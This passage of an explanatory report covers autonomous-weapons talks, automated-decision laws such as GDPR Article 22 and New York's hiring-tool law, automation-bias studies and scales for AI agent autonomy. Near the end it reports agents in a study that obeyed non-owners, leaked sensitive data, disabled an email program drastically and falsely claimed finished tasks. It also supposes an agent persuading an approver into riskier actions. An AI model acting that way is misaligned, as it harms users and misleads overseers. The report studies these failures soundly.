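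Sari objects that the law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack. An officer can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets, but that doesn't show whether what the weapon has just detected is a launcher or a civilian van. The weapon has to check that itself, unless it hands the decision back to a person or breaks off the attack whenever the case is beyond its abilities. Handing the decision back slows the attack and defeats much of the purpose of using an autonomous weapon. Sari concludes that the ICRC's position, taken to its logical conclusion, would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. His point about timing seems right, but it also makes the limits more important, because they are the main protection left when the weapon's own check fails.

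The duty came out of the final negotiations weaker than its supporters wanted. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) complained that the draft had already lost its restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked. The day before the adoption, the chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. In the transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states'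 existing obligations.

The Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 went further in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reporting that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. Some of it remained, since the chair still listed a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures attached, when he presented the report a week later. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this requirement sets no new legal standard and doesn't mean constant direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia wanted to let each state decide the forms of control. If each state interprets the requirement for itself, it can easily comply on paper, even where the definition of the weapon is hard to evade.

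### The November 2026 conference

The report went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, where Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The talks ended on 21 November without adopting the proposal. Instead, member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

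The definition therefore remains a working text for at least two more years. The December draft expressly allowed it to be changed later and certain types of system to be excluded, and Turkey pointed to a similar reservation in the September version. A state that cannot exclude its weapons by reinterpreting "select" could still try to have them listed as exceptions.

Supporters of a treaty have another route. The Stop Killer Robots briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference. Every country could take part, including those outside the convention, but the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to sign any resulting treaty.

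## Automated-decision laws: whether a person took part in the decision

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but laws on automated decisions have applied to companies for years. A bank or employer that lets software decide alone takes on legal duties that it can often avoid by having a person take part in the decision. The European Union, New York City and California each define that participation differently, and firms have adapted to those definitions.

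### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

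Courts treat the right as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" makes this an oversight-based rule. It covers both a crude program that rejects everyone from certain postcodes and an accurate one that weighs many facts. Read literally, it would no longer cover either program if a clerk pressed a button to confirm each rejection.

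Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The Working Party was the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the line about fabricated involvement when the draft appeared. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles don't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything they add themselves.

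Dutch courts have applied this standard to Uber, which deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the city's court of appeal disagreed about several of the drivers, finding that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees knew or how qualified they were. The outcome depended on who had to produce the evidence, since the drivers could not see what happened in Kraków.

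Regulators are still working out what counts as a good review. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offers companies a tool for designing one and notes that there are few court precedents. In the final version, published that July, the authority asks reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's input data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who has only the input data is unlikely to notice relevant facts missing from it.

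### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The draft guidelines contrasted an algorithm that grants or refuses a loan with a person who decides based on an automatically produced profile. Privacy International wanted that distinction defined more firmly. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to address it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It sends the resulting scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied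 information and that its clients made the decisions.

If that was right, SCHUFA owed OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because it had made no decision, even though it knew how it had calculated the score. The lender might owe her one but didn't have the information. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the question to the CJEU.

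The CJEU considered Article 22's three conditions in turn. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and software alone produced the score. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. For this, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

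The ruling placed the decision earlier in the process, when the score was produced and no person was involved. A loan officer's presence at the bank could no longer alone take the score out of Article 22. The judges said a narrower reading would risk letting companies circumvent the article by splitting the work among several parties. The Pentagon's directive has a similar gap when a program on a server selects a truck as a target and a drone destroys it.

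Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides one.

The phrase "draws strongly" is the weak point because it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its clients do. If banks began lending to many people with low scores after looking at their payslips, the same score might no longer count as a decision, and the risk to borrowers would really have changed. But a bank could also grant a few exceptions for show, and the ruling sets no minimum number that would rule this out. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that loan officers have stopped thinking, since a conscientious officer would mostly agree with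 an accurate score.

### New York's hiring law and its three triggers

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, goes further than the EU in one respect by covering hiring software that only assists a person, provided that it does so "substantially". An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

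The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of a group that the tool selects by the share it selects from the most-selected group. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and employers need not act on a bad result, according to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), though other laws still forbid discrimination.

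Under the final rule, a tool "substantially" assists if the employer does any of three things with its score, ranking or recommendation:

- relies on it alone, with no other factors considered
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Early screening counts as a decision, so having a manager make the final offer doesn't by itself exempt an employer. The second trigger is easier to avoid. If a firm gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 30%, the law applies. Moving ten points from experience to the interview would put the software and the interview at 40% each. The law would then no longer apply, because the software wouldn't outweigh the interview, even though neither the software nor its weight had changed. Most recruiters probably don't use explicit percentages,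 which makes the employer's own description of its process even more important.

Employers make that judgement themselves. The law provides no formal way to challenge it, and the city keeps no central register of audits.

### What the low numbers in New York can and cannot prove

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began, looking for the published audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. With a follow-up survey, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

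The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing report. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also have notified candidates by post or email, or put the documents where nobody finds them. Researchers can't tell from outside which reason applies. They call this "null compliance", because they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

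The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 267 employers the law covers. If 40% used a covered tool, about 107 should have posted an audit, and 14 reports would mean that only about 13% complied. If 10% used one, about half complied, and if only 5% did, nearly all complied.

Some signs suggest that employers avoid the law in different ways. Of the 26 firms that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. A few employers told job seekers that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is closer to the European test and is not enough to exempt them from New York's law. They may have been trying to avoid the law or may have misunderstood it. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

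The published results are also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Those clients violated the duty to publish rather than using the definition to avoid the law. They had reason to, because a published ratio of 0.7 could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit costing far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

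Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. One firm in the Cornell survey still used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These firms changed how they choose applicants, so they weren't gaming the law. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and nobody has to audit them.

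More reports appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered all the public audits they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. The share of required audits that this represents is still unknown.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

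*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains, however, that those 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 problems involved such things as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. They show that the city checked badly, but they don't involve employers that had decided the law didn't cover them. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. Job seekers can rarely tell that a tool is in use, so complaints are a poor way to find employers that have wrongly decided the law doesn't cover them.

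The Cornell study proposes changing the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This is close to a capability-based definition. It would stop firms from avoiding the law by adjusting percentages, but it would also require audits of some tools that recruiters barely look at.

### California: a reviewer who knows, looks and can say no

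California also considered a broad trigger. The regulations it formally proposed in November 2024 covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. A score that a person used as a "primary factor" would have been enough, much as in New York. Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that people should be able to opt out only of significant decisions made without human involvement. Another comment in the file published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) argued that the underlying statute gives no power to regulate human decisions merely because technology informs them.

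In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the lawyers Reed and Favagehi noted at the time. Its board approved the rules 5–0 that July. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* describes heavy lobbying before the vote. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until the start of 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so there is no record yet of how they behave under that part.

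A technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* lists three requirements for human involvement under the regulations. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated under the law.

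The table applies the three laws to the same software, which scores job applicants.

| How the employer uses the score | EU, Article 22 | New York City | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| An untrained clerk confirms every rejection unread | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| A trained recruiter with authority reads the whole file, but the score counts most | Probably doesn't apply, unless the result nearly always follows the score | Applies | Doesn't apply |
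| The same recruiter gives the score and the interview equal weight | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

California's test is harder to evade than one that requires only a person's presence. A firm can't pass by hiring someone just to click through decisions, and an investigator can request training records and check whether the reviewer's account can reverse a rejection. The analysis requirement is harder to verify. A recruiter with 200 files to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the definition sets no minimum time. It also doesn't take into account how many errors reviewers catch, the figure that distinguished the useful invoice approver from the useless one.

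Firms have a reason to aim for the minimum human involvement that the rules accept. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, describes the "human involvement" exception as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". That is a fair description of the rules, and a company that follows the advice properly will have trained reviewers where it might have had none. But the duties it avoids include notifying people and letting them opt out or appeal, so applicants get a reviewer they never meet and lose those protections.

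### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Human oversight is a useful safeguard only if reviewers catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green found that research does not support the policies' assumption that people can provide the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official who failed to correct it. He proposed that agencies show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it.

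One experiment suggests how large the problem can be. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, so that the first ten were correct and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
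| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All the participants knew how to interpret the output, could see the image and were free to disagree, so they would have met California's conditions. Yet even the most experienced group made errors on more than half of the cases with a bad suggestion. Experience evidently helps, though that group had only five people. The task was also artificial, since no patient depended on the answers.

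Bias in hiring and lending is also hard for a reviewer to catch, because a single biased rejection rarely looks like a mistake. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time may be unable to see a pattern that an audit of a thousand would reveal. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants received recommendations about job or loan applicants from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

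Reviewers do better in some settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gives call workers a risk score for each family. A technical fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. The records showed that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but the decisions were real. The workers also had information the score did not reflect, because they had spoken to the caller and could consult other records. This supports the Dutch regulator's emphasis on information from outside the algorithm, and suggests considering what information a reviewer has before considering their seniority.

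### Oversight as a duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats human involvement differently from Article 22. It defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", and its preamble explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. This combines an oversight-based definition with a capability-based one, but the combination has little practical effect because the Act sets no threshold of autonomy at which stricter rules begin. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring.

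The law separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, Article 14 will require makers to design such systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust them, and override or stop them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority interprets human involvement under the article as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions. Employers and banks will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

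So a firm that adds a human reviewer to its hiring software may no longer be covered by the law in New York or California, but under the AI Act this meets only some of the requirements. The Act has an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. But the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and most software that ranks applicants does.

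When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, 16% get past both. But 40% get through if both people miss the same matches, for example because the photographs are blurred.

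## AI agent levels based on the user's role

Laws on automated decisions apply to one decision at a time, such as the refusal of a loan. An AI agent can make dozens of decisions in a task, and its user may take some of them, approve others and be unaware of the rest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, ranks agents by the role left to the user across the whole task. It defines autonomy by oversight, as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement".

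### One agent in five roles

Feng and colleagues follow one imaginary agent through their five levels. The agent can browse the web, operate programs, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level.

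At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request and proposes lines of code once the user starts analysing data. It does nothing else until the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion. This level suits high-stakes expert work where somebody has to answer for mistakes.

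At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might analyze the data and leave the agent to read the reports. If the agent hits a paywall, it asks the user what to do. If it starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its share of the work.

At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent now plans and does most of the research, and asks the user's opinion on matters such as which studies deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly.

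At level 4 the user is an approver, who lists in advance the actions that need consent, such as logging in to a website. For example, an agent asked for a report shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. Before compiling the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks the user for a yes or no. A level 3 agent might instead ask what kind of report the user wants.

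At level 5, the user is only an observer. The agent picks its own research questions, finds the data and rewrites the report several times. When something blocks it, it tries again or tries another approach. The user can read its activity log but can control it only with an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

The last column of the table translates these roles into the four kinds of oversight.

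| Level | User's role | Controls the user holds | What oversight is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, and calls on the agent or approves its suggestions | None |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan and the results, hands tasks over and takes them back | Control of the delegated tasks, and approval of each step in them |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent | Control of the whole task |
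| 4 | Approver | Accepts or refuses consequential actions | Control, and any say in the rest of the work |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log, can shut the agent off | Control and approval, and monitoring too if nobody follows the log live |

At level 5, the top of the scale, an attentive observer is still monitoring the agent, but can intervene only by stopping it. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a car would not count as autonomous if someone monitored it that closely.

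Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. They see possible exceptions when the material is so complex that a user's interventions make the result worse, or when the agent runs in a sealed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything outside it.

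### A design decision separate from capability

In the running example, the agent moves from the lowest level to the highest while its abilities and surroundings stay the same, so its level must depend on something else. Feng and colleagues conclude that the developer decides how autonomous an agent is.

They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

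*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this distinction with five levels for each property, and places reversibility under agency. The autonomy design determines whether a person must approve the deletion of a file, but the tool determines whether anyone can restore it. Removing the approver therefore matters far more for an agent that can delete the only copy of a database than for one that can only write drafts, although both would move up the same number of levels on the user-role scale.

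The argument shows that developers can choose a level, but not that they will choose freely. Each approval takes the user's time, and as an agent improves, fewer approvals prevent a mistake, which gives developers a commercial reason to remove them. The level is also only partly independent of the agent's capability. A developer can keep a capable agent at level 1, but a weak agent given a hard task and no help will fail at level 5.

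### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make a developer's choice visible to others. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. They suggest that outside bodies issue the certificates, such as government agencies (like the UK AI Security Institute), nonprofits (like the evaluator METR), or companies, much as the internet firm Cloudflare issues security certificates for websites.

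The developer would give the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The body would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

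A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent may face new situations where it should ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may give the user new tasks to delegate. The developer would then have to apply again, though the review could be quicker for a minor update.

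These conditions would make the certificate harder to game than a label developers assign to their own agents, as carmakers do for their cars with the SAE driving levels. They could also make it expensive, since a company that rewrites its agent's prompt every week might need a review every week. The conditions cover only the agent and its software environment, not the user. If an office replaces a careful approver with one who accepts everything, the certificate would presumably stay valid, because the model, prompts, tools and software environment are unchanged.

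Certificates could help in building systems from several agents. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. They also warn against overstating the difference between neighbouring levels. A level 5 agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

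### Measuring how much help an agent needs

A certifying body would need a way to check a developer's claim. Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources, but Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't capture how the agent and the user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, either a person or another AI, helps the agent with a set of tasks and records every kind of help given.

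In the first round the agent works alone. If its score reaches a chosen threshold on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If not, the user approves and rejects its actions in the second round, as at level 4. If it fails again, the user also gives advice in the third, as at level 3. The rounds continue until the agent passes, and its level is determined by the least user involvement it needed to pass. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

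This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. Suppose two agents are both designed to ask for advice but carry on if nobody answers. Working alone, one scores 90% and the other 60%. If the threshold is 80%, the first agent is at level 5 and the second is at a lower level, although their users have the same role. A better model would raise the second agent's level without any change in oversight. The test measures an agent's design rather than its capability only if the agent stops and waits when it gets no reply.

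Developers can also game the threshold. A developer who wants a low autonomy level can argue for a high pass mark. An agent will need more help to score 95% than to score 80%, so it will look less autonomous under the stricter standard.

### When a setting changes the user's role

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can move it between levels while it works by switching modes with a keyboard shortcut. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews its actions instead.

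Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that most individual users and teams now start in auto mode. A classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, or directed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A certificate would deal with this by stating the highest level the product can reach. This suits a regulator who wants to know the worst case, but it doesn't show how people use the product day to day. It also doesn't account for the classifier's checks, which don't count as user involvement because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Switching to auto mode therefore raises the agent's level even if the classifier stops more harmful actions than the user did. Anthropic spent months testing whether auto mode was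 at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and apparently found the results good enough to change the default. The scale of user roles can't be used to compare their safety, because it doesn't measure how well anyone checks.

### Users who aren't human, and people who aren't users

The definition of the user includes other AI systems. Feng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot takes to a specialist medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. A medical agent that consults the chatbot at every stage may be at level 2 or 3 even though no human sees any of its work. A company could build a system in which nearly every agent has a low level and a closely involved "user", while the only person, at the top of the system, reads a log.

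A low level shows human oversight only if the user is human. Someone assessing a team of agents would have to trace the requests back to the first person and ask what that person can stop. Feng and colleagues intend the broad definition to cover systems of many agents, but they give no separate rating for a system as a whole.

The levels also don't specify how closely the observer must watch. Someone who follows the log live, ready to turn the agent off, is monitoring it, while someone who first opens the log on Monday is auditing it. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 17,280 actions in a 48-hour weekend, so the live observer can prevent far more than the Monday reader, yet both are at level 5. The paper lists the choice of monitoring tools and the design of the off switch as open questions.

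For approvers, it raises the possibility, more worrying than careless clicking, that an agent with goals contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. An agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Users can also misunderstand when they have to take over from an agent, as some participants did in research by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite.

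The scale also leaves out people whom the agent affects but who never asked it for anything, such as someone whose private details it puts in an email. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted access to system commands, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. In several cases, agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed "non-owners", people who interact with an agent but, unlike its owner, don't set it up or control its permissions. An owner's close involvement in their own requests gives no protection when the instruction comes from somebody else.

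### Levels that count tasks as well as oversight

Other schemes use similar level numbers with different meanings. The AI is the "consultant" at level 2 in an earlier five-level scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, whereas the user is the "consultant" at level 3 in the scale by Feng and colleagues.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an SAE-based scale of autonomy from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.3, it performs most tasks alone but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it performs every task in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in the others. At A.5, it can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

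The wording of the levels mixes ability with oversight, so one agent can fit two levels. Suppose an agent can process every invoice unaided, but its employer keeps a clerk ready to take over. The agent belongs at A.4 or A.5 based on the tasks it can perform, but at A.2 based on the clerk's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel justify combining the two by arguing that greater autonomy is possible only with weaker or less frequent oversight. That is true of the autonomy an agent exercises, but the invoice agent has all the ability of a higher level even with the clerk in place.

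Their scheme also rates "efficacy", an agent's power to change its environment, which the user's role doesn't cover. This separate scale runs from E.0 to E.5. An agent with extensive control over a simulated world gets E.3, the same as one with very limited powers in the physical world. They regard full autonomy as undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want. On this view, a level 5 agent needs quite different rules in a chemical plant than in a video game.

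The efficacy scale fits office software less well. Its middle category, "mediated" environments, covers agents that influence the outside world only through people. An agent that sends bank transfers needs no human intermediary but handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a first guide that needs refinement.

### Permission held below capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil give each agent two ratings in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). The Autonomous Capability Level describes what the agent can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level describes what the company lets it do. They compare this with employment, where a person may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval. They say Feng and colleagues describe human roles clearly but give no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of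 a given level.

| Permission | What the person does | What a mistake looks like | Matching capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Calls on the agent for each task | A local error the person corrects | C1: gives results when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice, then acts | Bad advice that may sway a decision | C2: reasons and advises |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises a workflow | An unwanted action, limited by supervision or reversal | C3: plans and uses tools for a set task |
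| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Usually a flaw in the design or instructions | C4: turns a goal into a long series of steps |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | A failure of governance | C5: runs a whole operation |

Reviewers begin with the capability rating, which limits the permission level. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level, and lower the permission until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system. The permission also can't exceed the accountability the company is willing to accept. At A5, the organisation that delegated the authority is responsible, so managers can't blame a supervisor who had no part in the decision.

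The company has applied these levels to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal alone, at A4, but the company holds it at A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data or waste computing time. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at A3, but the company allows it only to advise, at A2, because nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent record, and an engineer can't undo installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well.

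Rating capability and permission separately makes it harder for a firm to game the ratings by adding an approver. The permission rating falls, but the capability rating stays on record, so a reviewer can still see what the agent could do without the approver. The weak point is that the company rates its own systems with its own risk questionnaire. A3 also permits some actions without approval if people can reverse them or if the company has other ways to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues explain why they chose each level but don't report how many errors the supervisors caught, so the two cases illustrate the method without showing how much safer it made the systems.

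### Knowing when to hand over

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) extends the driving levels to AI systems in general to ask when a machine should refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to step in front of a car. At level 0, a factory arm repeats fixed movements. At level 1, a grammar checker suggests corrections, and at level 2, a robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles. At level 3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot works continuously but supervisors can override it, and at level 5, a digital farm manager runs the whole farm without oversight.

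To reach level 3, a system must be able to decide for itself when to return control to a person. Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, applied this criterion to the agents in their experiment and rated them at level 2. The agents sent emails, managed files and ran commands by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. One disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

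On this scale, an agent at a lower level can be more dangerous. An agent that can't tell when to ask for help is less autonomous than one that can, even if both have unrestricted access to the same machine. Classifying agents by the user's role would give a different result. The agents answered routine emails themselves and referred suspicious ones to their owners, which is close to level 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues. Their level was lower for other work, since people started most of the agents' actions and the agents often asked for detailed instructions. A rule that exempted "level 2 agents" would have to specify which scale it used.

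### How the AI Agent Index classified 30 products

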